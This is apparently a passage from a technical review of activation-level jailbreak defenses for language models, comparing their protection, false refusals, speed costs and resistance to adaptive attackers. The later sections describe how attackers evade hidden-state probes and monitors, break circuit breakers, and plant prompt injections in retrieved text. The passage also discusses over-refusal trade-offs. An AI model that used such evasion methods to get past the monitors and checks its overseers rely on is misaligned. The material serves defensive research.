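The weights λ₁ and λ₂ each rise while their limit is broken and fall while it is met, but never below zero. The developer therefore doesn't have to balance the three aims by hand, though the result may not meet both limits exactly.

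Li and Kasneci corrected vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows attack success averaged over these behaviours and seven conditions, including three kinds of attack absent from training.

| | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
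| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept an average of 88% of the intended effect on the larger Qwen model and slightly strengthened it on the other two. Ability scores stayed close to those with the original vectors, so the correction did little further damage but did not repair the damage from steering itself. On Llama, the original vectors lowered GSM8K scores by 5.6 to 6.8 points at standard strength, and the corrected ones lowered them by 6.2 to 7.2.

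Some individual results are weaker than the averages. At the highest strength, the corrigibility vector raised one attack's success on Llama by 47.2 points, and the corrected version still raised it by 12.5 points. Each vector also needs its own correction, which takes 90 to 120 minutes to learn on one GPU. An average of the three learned directions removed only about half of the loss of safety caused by a sycophancy vector, while a direction learned for that vector removed all of it.

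### What the correction settles for false refusals

Li and Kasneci make a strong case that steering for a purpose unrelated to safety need not weaken safety much. After they corrected one of their vectors, which was meant to shorten replies, a purpose close to Xiong and colleagues' JSON formatting, attack success fell below the unsteered rate. But none of their vectors was meant to reduce false refusals, and the intended effect of such a vector may be much harder to separate from the loss of safety.

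Their own results on Llama suggest as much. The original vectors happened to reduce false refusals on XSTest, and the correction removed most of that benefit. The self-awareness vector lowered false refusals by 4.4 points before the correction and 0.2 after it, and the corrigibility vector lowered them by 5.6 points before and 1.8 after. This fits the two-number example, although the changes are small.

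Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, came closer to testing the repair itself. They started with a refusal vector that caused false refusals and trained a replacement to produce the same later hidden states as the original on harmful prompts, and the same states as no steering on harmless ones.

| | Harmless FalseReject prompts fully answered | Plain harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
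| Qwen2.5 7B, undefended | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

On Qwen, the repair removed all the added false refusals but also nearly three quarters of the added protection. On Llama, it recovered less than half of the lost helpfulness and removed half of the added protection. The repaired Qwen was still slightly better than the undefended model on both measures, by about 16 of roughly 320 prompts on each, so some improvement without a trade-off may be possible. However, Aravindan and colleagues tested only direct harmful requests, and the losses Goyal and Daumé found appeared mainly under jailbreaks.

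A more decisive experiment would apply Li and Kasneci's correction to a vector designed to reduce false refusals, then test the steered model against jailbreaks. Until someone does that, a developer who uses steering to reduce false refusals should assume it has made the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, unless tests with the steering on show otherwise.

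## What the defenses add in time and computation

When a defense slows a model, it affects every user, not just those who get false refusals. Sheng and colleagues call AlphaSteer's extra computation negligible compared with the model's own, and Dang and colleagues describe TERM's overhead as modest.

Extra work while the model reads the prompt delays the first word, and extra work on each new token slows the rest of the answer. Server operators also care about throughput, the number of tokens the server writes per second for all users together. The speed each user sees can be much lower. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) describes a 24-hour test in which a server handling ten requests at a time wrote 108.84 tokens per second in total, but only about 11 to 15 for each request. Developers also have to prepare the defense before switching it on.

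### Operations per token

A language model uses nearly every parameter once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N operations per token, not counting the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 16 billion operations per token.

Llama's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so adding a vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions. AlphaSteer multiplies the state by a full matrix instead, which takes

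2 × 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 34 million operations

The sparse autoencoder that O'Brien and colleagues used on Phi-3 Mini requires more computation. Turning a state of 3,072 numbers into 24,576 feature values takes 2 × 3,072 × 24,576 ≈ 151 million operations. The encoder has to compute every value even to clamp a single feature, because the choice of which values to keep depends on all of them.

Cunningham and colleagues give the example of probing a 27-billion-parameter model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per state. A linear probe that reads every layer takes 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

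| Added work | Operations per token | Protected model's own operations | Added share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector at one layer | 4,096 | 16 billion | 0.00003% |
| AlphaSteer's matrix at one layer | 34 million | 16 billion | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder's encoder at one layer | 151 million | 7.6 billion | 2% |
| Linear probe on all layers | 377,000 | 54 billion | 0.0007% |
| Separate 4-billion-parameter classifier | 8 billion | 54 billion | 15% |

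Using AlphaSteer at ten layers would add about 2% to the model's computation. Rerouting adds nothing once the developer has merged the trained changes into the model's weights. By this count, all the hidden-state defenses add little computation, and only the separate classifier adds much. That difference helps explain how Anthropic cut its system's total overhead from 23.7% to roughly 1% after it put a probe in front of its classifier.

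### Measured speeds

Defenses look worse in timing tests. Dang and colleagues ran TERM on Llama 3.1 8B with one A100, a data-center GPU. It wrote 45.03 tokens per second, 94.3% of the undefended model's speed, so each token took about 22.2 milliseconds instead of 20.9. Conditional activation steering (CAST) ran at a similar speed. Two other defenses, ROSE and Self-CD, were slower because both compare the model's predictions under two prompts and so need a second pass for every token. Partial orthogonalization was also slower than TERM, which the operation count alone would not have predicted, since it only has to remove one direction from the hidden state.

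The 94.3% figure comes from 70 jailbreak prompts and 20 harmless questions that look dangerous. It also depends on how fast the undefended model was. An A100 can read the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in roughly 10 milliseconds, so the test, at 20.9 milliseconds per token, probably used research code that ran far below the hardware's top speed. If TERM still added 1.3 milliseconds on a server that took 10 milliseconds per token, it would increase the time by about 13% instead of 6%.

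vLLM is one of the most popular open-source programs for running language models on production servers. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, built steering into vLLM and timed it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used vectors of zeros so that steering would not change the length of the answers. The table shows tokens per second, with the loss of speed in brackets. Short answers had up to 128 tokens and long ones up to 2,048.

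| Steering | One request, short | Many requests, short | One request, long | Many requests, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 10,248 | 67.8 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 60.6 (11%) | 9,194 (10%) | 58.6 (14%) | 7,244 (4%) |
| All layers | 53.3 (21%) | 8,991 (12%) | 56.8 (16%) | 7,074 (6%) |
| Three vectors, all layers | 44.4 (34%) | 8,307 (19%) | 52.3 (23%) | 6,854 (9%) |

Adding a vector at all 28 layers takes about 43,000 additions, roughly 0.001% of this model's computation, yet a single short request ran 21% slower. Steering one layer added 1.7 milliseconds per token, and steering the other 27 added another 2.3 in total. Much of the slowdown therefore seems to come from having steering switched on at all. With all layers steered, the delay before the first token rose from 45 to 51 milliseconds, which no user would notice.

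These percentages would probably be lower for a larger model, because a fixed delay of a few milliseconds is a smaller share of the time when each token takes longer to compute. The test also used zero vectors, which don't change the model's output, so it measured only speed. A real defense does change the output, and it saves computation when the model refuses an attack in one sentence instead of writing a long answer.

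*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports a larger slowdown. On an H100, a newer GPU than the A100, activation steering raised the time per token from about 10 milliseconds to about 15. The gap widened when the server handled 16 requests at once, whereas in the EasySteer tests the relative loss shrank with more requests. Both results can be right because they depend on how each group implemented steering. The KV cache group also had a reason to emphasize the slowdown, because it was proposing an alternative that edits the model's stored record of the prompt once and doesn't intervene again during the answer. That alternative ran almost as fast as the undefended model.

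### Why a tiny edit can slow the model

A GPU runs a model as a long sequence of small programs called kernels, which the computer's main processor normally has to launch one by one. To save time, servers record the sequence once as a CUDA graph and replay it as a unit. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) reports that, compared with launching the kernels individually, one form of recording made prompt processing 1.70 times as fast and recording the entire pass made it 1.93 times as fast.

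Researchers usually add a defense as a hook, a piece of Python code that runs between layers. A hook hands control back to the main processor, which a CUDA graph doesn't allow because it replays a recorded sequence of operations. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *vLLM Hook v1* that ordinary hooks work only in the slower mode without CUDA graphs. In the LMSYS setting, the model would take 70 to 93% longer to read a prompt without the graphs, even if the hook only added a vector.

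Ko and colleagues' plug-in instead builds the edit into the recorded sequence. They say this adds only a small overhead while the model generates text, but they give no figure. They also warn developers against reading or editing too many states.

Servers also save time by combining several steps into one kernel, so the intermediate results never reach the GPU's main memory. This is a particular problem for TERM, which uses the attention weights to measure how widely the model spreads its attention. FlashAttention, the standard method for computing attention quickly, works through the text in blocks and discards the weights as it goes. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) presents a modified version that also saves the weights above a chosen threshold. TERM's formula uses every weight in its window, so the saved weights might give only an approximate answer.

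TERM could instead recompute only the weights it needs, for one layer and the newest token. The main obstacle is the engineering work, since the computation is small. With 32 sets of weights, 128 numbers per comparison and a window of 256 tokens, it would take about 2 million operations, far fewer than AlphaSteer's matrix requires.

Reading hidden states can be slow too, if the system copies them off the GPU. At two bytes per number, the 46-layer model in the probe example produces about 377 kilobytes of hidden states per token. A server generating 10,000 tokens per second would have to copy about 3.8 gigabytes per second. If the probe runs on the GPU, only its score has to be copied.

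*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for exporting large amounts of a model's internal data. The system slowed processing by 0.4 to 6.8% when all requests were available in advance, and by about 6% on average when they arrived over time under moderate load. Comparable tools added between 2 and 15 times as much delay. Probes would probably add less delay than these figures suggest, because they don't need to export the data.

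Yu and colleagues also checked whether reading the states changes the model's output. On a small Qwen model, reading the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical. Reading some of the numbers used to compute attention changed the output slightly, because it split up steps that the server would otherwise have combined. A probe on the residual stream should therefore not change the answer, as its supporters say, but a probe that reads other parts of the model might.

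### Many users at once

At each step, a busy server gathers tokens from many users' requests into the rows of one large table, and new requests can join while others finish. A fixed edit suits this arrangement because every row gets the same vector, but a gated defense has to edit some rows and not others.

Suppose that a gate flags 1% of requests and that the server pauses whenever a flagged request needs an edit. With 100 requests in progress, the chance that at least one is flagged is

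1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The pause would then slow most steps for everyone, including the 99% of users whose requests the gate had passed. A test with one request at a time can't show this slowdown. Xu and colleagues' test with many requests doesn't show whether it occurs either, because they applied the same edit to all of them.

Blum and colleagues avoid the pause by keeping the gate's decision on the GPU. In their version of CAST, one kernel writes a yes or no for each token at layer 12, and the steering kernel in later layers checks that value before adding the refusal vector. Both kernels are part of the recorded sequence. The researchers tested ten methods, including steering and jailbreak detection, on four models. They report negligible overhead and no measurable slowdown from methods that were installed but inactive. They also say that EasySteer's fast mode supports only some kinds of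 steering and that the rest run significantly slower.

Sparse autoencoders also need a lot of working memory on the GPU, which leaves less room for the stored data of conversations in progress. The server can then handle fewer users at once, even if each token takes no longer to generate. Blum and colleagues' system frees this memory when the autoencoder is inactive, but a defense that checks every request would rarely be inactive.

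The software can affect speed more than the choice of defense does. For long answers with all layers steered, EasySteer generated 7,074 tokens per second, while two research tools for steering, pyreft and repeng, generated 653 and 317. Most of that difference probably comes from vLLM, which EasySteer runs on, since the other two run on a general research library. A slowdown measured with research tools is therefore a poor estimate of what a company would see. It could be too high because the hooks are inefficient, or too low because the undefended model was already slow.

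### Preparing a defense for each model

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) divides the work of steering into one-time training, setup for each new concept, and computation on each token. Fixed vectors add almost no computation per token but need new setup for every concept. A safety defense may need only one concept, refusal, but developers have to repeat the setup for each model.

The training is quick. On Llama 3.1 8B, Sheng and colleagues prepared AlphaSteer in 90 seconds. Conventional refusal training on the same amount of data took 20 minutes, and rerouting took about as long. Among the steering methods they compared, CAST needed the most preparation because it searches over layers and thresholds.

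Choosing the settings is harder. Sheng and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 for Llama, 0.45 for Qwen and 0.14 for Gemma. TERM is even more sensitive to the layer it edits. When Dang and colleagues moved the edit on Llama from layer 12 to layer 32, refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 1.2% to 98.8%, while the defense still stopped 99% of attacks. Editing the last 128 tokens instead of the last 8 raised those refusals to 15.6%.

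Developers have no reliable shortcut for finding the right layer, so they still have to run the defended model and check its answers. Dang and colleagues found that many layers separated harmful requests from arithmetic problems well. When they replaced the arithmetic with everyday harmless instructions, the separation was weaker in many layers and sometimes no better than chance.

Suppose a developer tries 60 combinations of layer, strength and window on 1,000 prompts each, with answers averaging 300 tokens. Generating those 18 million tokens would take 111 hours at 45 tokens per second, roughly TERM's speed in the timing test. A server generating 5,000 tokens per second would finish in an hour, but the developer would still have to grade 60,000 answers.

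## How well the protection holds against attackers who adapt

Runtime activation defenses lower the attack success rate, but they also cause wrong answers and false refusals and slow the model down. Most of the success rates so far were measured on fixed collections of known attacks, whereas a real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and change it. An attack is adaptive if someone designs it with knowledge of the defense or adjusts it to the defense's responses.

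### Why known attacks overstate the protection

Developers often train or tune their defenses on attacks much like the ones in the test, so a low success rate may only show that the defense works against familiar attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original papers. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

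Attackers can raise their chance of success just by retrying. If a defense lets through 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A test that sends each attack once would measure only the 2% rate.

Results also depend on what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

| Access | What the attacker sees | Where this is realistic |
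|---|---|---|
| Full internals | Weights, hidden states and gradients | Models with published weights |
| Output scores | The probability of each possible next token | Some services for programmers |
| Text only | The finished answer | Ordinary chat services |

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its steering or probes, so those defenses mainly matter when a company runs the model for its customers. Tests with full access are still useful because they show whether a defense depends on secrecy, and because attacks developed on one model often work on another.

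Even a strong adaptive test can't prove that a defense is secure. On a subset of the scenarios used by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time.

### Defenses that failed

Only one of those 12 defenses, circuit breakers, works on hidden states. Nasr and colleagues attacked it with an automated method that learned from the model's behavior and reached 100% success on HarmBench. In the original HarmBench tests, attacks on the rerouted Llama 3 had succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Nasr's team checked successful attacks by hand, which matters because this defense often produces gibberish.

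The JBShield detector checks a model's hidden states for two signals, one of a harmful subject and one of a jailbreak. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) used full access to bypass it on Llama 3 8B with a success rate of up to 53.4%, where its developers had reported 0%. The 53.4% counts only requests for which the attack produced a candidate prompt, and corresponds to 47 of the 100 requests they started with. JBShield's developers had also tested it against attacks modified to target it. Adaptive tests by a defense's own designers are evidently weak evidence if the designers don't try hard enough to break it.

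Attackers who adapt can also evade probes. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that attackers with full access could often cut a probe's detection rate for harmful cases from 100% to 0%, while about 90% of the attacks still drew harmful answers. Attackers who saw only output scores partly evaded detection. Retraining the probe on examples that had fooled it didn't solve the problem, even after more than 70 rounds.

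An attacker who evades a monitor may also get worse help from the model. When Bailey and colleagues made a model write database code without alerting a monitor designed to detect such code, the code was wrong more often. They tested only one kind of harmless programming, so the result is only weak evidence that the same would happen with other difficult tasks, including dangerous requests.

### Checking several layers at once

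Derya and Sunar propose replacing JBShield with Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). RTV compares each prompt with the usual patterns for plain harmless and plain harmful requests, and flags any that fits neither. It leaves plain harmful requests to the model's own refusal training.

The system computes a refusal direction r at each of three layers (18, 25 and 32 in Llama 3 8B). It then measures how closely the states of the last five prompt tokens point along it:

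reading at layer l, token p = cos(r at layer l, h at layer l and token p)

The 15 readings form a fingerprint, f. To judge whether a fingerprint is unusual, RTV uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from an average in units of the normal variation:

distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is a group's average fingerprint and Σ describes how the group's readings vary together. RTV computes the distances to the harmless and harmful groups and keeps the smaller one.

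Suppose RTV takes two unrelated readings, each varying by about 0.1, and that harmless prompts average (0.2, 0.2) while harmful ones average (−0.4, −0.4). In units of 0.1, a new prompt at (0, −0.3) is √(2² + 5²) = 5.4 from the harmless average and √(4² + 1²) = 4.1 from the harmful average. Its score is the smaller distance, 4.1. If the threshold is 3, RTV flags the prompt, although its readings lie between the two averages.

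Derya and Sunar set RTV's threshold to flag 5% of legitimate prompts. At that setting, RTV caught all 164 attack prompts that they had developed against JBShield, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught 81%. They also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design, calibration data and threshold. The best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. RTV adds very little computation because it reads states that the model computes anyway.

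The paper argues that RTV is hard to evade because suppressing refusal moves the model's internal states away from the harmless pattern, but evading RTV requires matching that pattern. The attacker's search stopped after 600 steps. A longer search might do better, though the successful attacks mostly finished early, after 181 steps on average.

The 7% figure covers only one family of attacks on one small model. RTV caught 58% of prompts from PAIR, which are written in natural language, while JBShield caught 77%. An attacker may therefore succeed more often with an ordinary-sounding prompt than with a search that takes a lot of compute. The 5% false-alarm rate is a hundred times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system flagged. The harmless test prompts were everyday instructions, so the rate could be higher for harmless questions that sound dangerous.

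### Following a prompt through the whole model

Another detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), follows the prompt through every layer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a jailbreak resembles a harmful request in some layers and a harmless one in others, whereas a harmless prompt stays near other harmless prompts throughout.

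MTK stores the hidden states of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. For each new prompt it does the following:

1. At every layer, it ranks the 1,600 stored prompts by distance from the new one.
2. It finds the ten nearest harmless prompts and averages their ranks.
3. It passes the list of averages, one per layer, to an anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts.

If the ten nearest neighbors are all harmless, their ranks are 1 to 10 and average 5.5, the lowest possible. If harmless and malicious neighbors alternate, the harmless ones might have ranks 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, which average 11. The average should stay near 5.5 at most layers for a harmless prompt, but rise and fall across layers for a jailbreak.

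In the comparison with other detectors, attackers had full access and tailored their attack to each detector. MTK caught 76% of attacks on Llama 2 with 5% false alarms, and 85% on Vicuna with 4%. Four earlier detectors that read the model's internal signals caught at most 28% on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 17% of attacks on Llama 2 would both escape MTK and get a harmful answer, compared with an average of 60% for the other detectors. They multiplied the attack's success rate by the share that MTK missed, so the true figure is higher if the prompts that evade MTK are also most likely to work.

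MTK falsely flagged only 2% of the OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous. But a quarter of its stored harmless prompts also came from OR-Bench, so the test favored it. When the researchers added similar prompts to the training data of seven other detectors, all seven raised fewer false alarms, but six also caught fewer attacks. MTK's low false-alarm rate therefore seems partly due to its design.

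A more serious doubt about the adaptive test is that the researchers had to attack an approximation of MTK. Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't directly calculate how a small change to the prompt will affect them. MTK's resistance may come partly from this obstacle, which wouldn't stop an attacker who learns by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues accept that a stronger attack might keep a harmful prompt close to harmless ones at every layer.

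### Training the model to ignore the disguise

Activation consistency training changes the weights instead of adding a detector. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied it to five models that reason at length before answering. Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a jailbreak version of it. Training makes the model's states for the disguised version match the original model's states for the plain one:

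loss = sum of ‖h′(disguised request) − h(plain request)‖² over all layers and shared tokens

The shared tokens are the last few, typically about six, before the model starts to reason. They mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Suppose a plain request has the state (2, 5, 6), which leads to a refusal, while its disguised version has (2, 5, 2), which leads to an answer. The loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. If training moves the disguised version to (2, 5, 5), the loss falls to 1 and the model should refuse. A similar loss on ordinary instructions keeps their states close to where they were originally.

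About 100 pairs and 100 ordinary instructions were enough for each model. Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacking model received only the defended model's replies and a score for how harmful they were.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, trained | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
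| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% | 33% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 75.9% | 70.1% |

The protection is impressive on three of the five models, but MMLU scores fell by 2.7 to 7.9 points, far more than in the original circuit breakers paper. Shah and colleagues compared this method with training the model to give the same written output for both versions of a request. Training on outputs lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.4 points, but adaptive attacks succeeded 15 to 57% of the time on four of the models. On GPT-OSS-20B, both methods held the attack success rate to 1%, so training on outputs was clearly the better choice there.

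This training produces no alarms, so the error comparable to a false alarm is refusing a harmless prompt, which MMLU doesn't measure. Shah and colleagues report such refusals for a steering vector that they derived from the trained model and added to the original one. On Qwen3-8B, a moderate strength made the model refuse 61% of jailbreaks and no harmless prompts, and doubling the strength raised these figures to 100% and 21%. On the smaller Qwen model, a strength that blocked 99% of jailbreaks also made the model refuse 56% of harmless prompts. These figures come from original models with the vector added, so they don't show how often the trained models refuse harmless prompts.

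Shah and colleagues did not test attackers with access to gradients, and they warn that such attackers might succeed.

### A fixed edit confined to untrusted text

Fixed edits have done the most damage in ordinary use, but one recent design limits this by editing only part of the input. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else. The defense edits only the text that the model's tools retrieve:

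h′ = (length of h) × (h − αd) / (length of h − αd)

The direction d represents treating text as an instruction to follow, and α sets the strength of the subtraction. After subtracting, the formula rescales the state to its original length. For example, subtracting (3, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), which is rescaled to (0, 5). Because the edit is always on, attackers have no detector to fool, and any harm to honest users shows up as unfinished tasks rather than false alarms.

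The defense cut the success rate of an attacker that repeatedly revised its injections from 67% to 17.5% on one model and from 73% to 18.8% on another. Attackers who knew the defense's exact vector and strength succeeded in at most 2 of 52 cases. Across five models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, the defended models completed 93 to 100% as many harmless tasks as the undefended ones. The loss was larger on a harder set of tasks, where one model kept only 79% of its performance.

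Russinovich found that, with the defense on, each attempt to make the model use a tool of the attacker's choice had a 0.7% success rate, but attackers still succeeded in 3 of 18 cases within 24 attempts. The defense was much weaker against attacks that leave the choice of tool alone but change a detail of what the model does with it. With 24 attempts per case and only text to go on, these attacks succeeded in 13 of 18 cases, compared with all 18 without the defense.

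### Defenses without an adaptive test

Several methods with good results on known attacks have not been tested against attackers who adapt, so their safety figures only measure protection against people who don't. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on TERM to future work, and the original tests of conditional activation steering and OPIUM included no jailbreaks.

### What partial protection is worth

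One view is that a defense can be useful even if experts can break it. Many people who misuse chatbots don't design their own attacks. Some WildChat users, for example, pasted in prompts they had found online. Bailey and colleagues' better probes typically caught more than 90% of ordinary jailbreaks with a 1% false-alarm rate, although adaptive attacks defeated them. Nasr and colleagues, who criticize current defenses, accept that detectors can block some unsophisticated attacks. A defense can also make attacks take more time and resources, as RTV did.

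The opposing view is that circuit breakers cause extra refusals for honest users whether or not the defense stops attackers. Attackers also have more reason to persist. Someone determined to get dangerous instructions may try dozens of wordings, while a nurse with an urgent question may give up after one refusal.

Which view is more convincing depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues report how many computed-string attacks MTK caught at several false-alarm rates when attackers did not adapt. The table applies their results to a million requests, of which 100 are attacks.

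| False-alarm rate | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped for each attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 1% | 74 | 10,000 | 135 |
| 5% | 93 | 50,000 | 538 |

Most of the encouraging results for RTV and MTK were measured at a 5% false positive rate. At that rate, blocking requests outright with either detector would probably frustrate too many of a service's users. At 0.1%, MTK would miss four out of five attacks even if attackers didn't adapt. MTK would make more sense as a first check, like Anthropic's probe.

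The value of a defense also depends on the kind of harm. Stopping 90% of known attacks helps a lot when many casual users cause most of the damage, as with harassment. If one skilled person could do most of it, as with a biological weapon, the success rate of adaptive attacks matters most. Strong protection with a low false-alarm rate seems possible for a narrow subject, since paid testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier.
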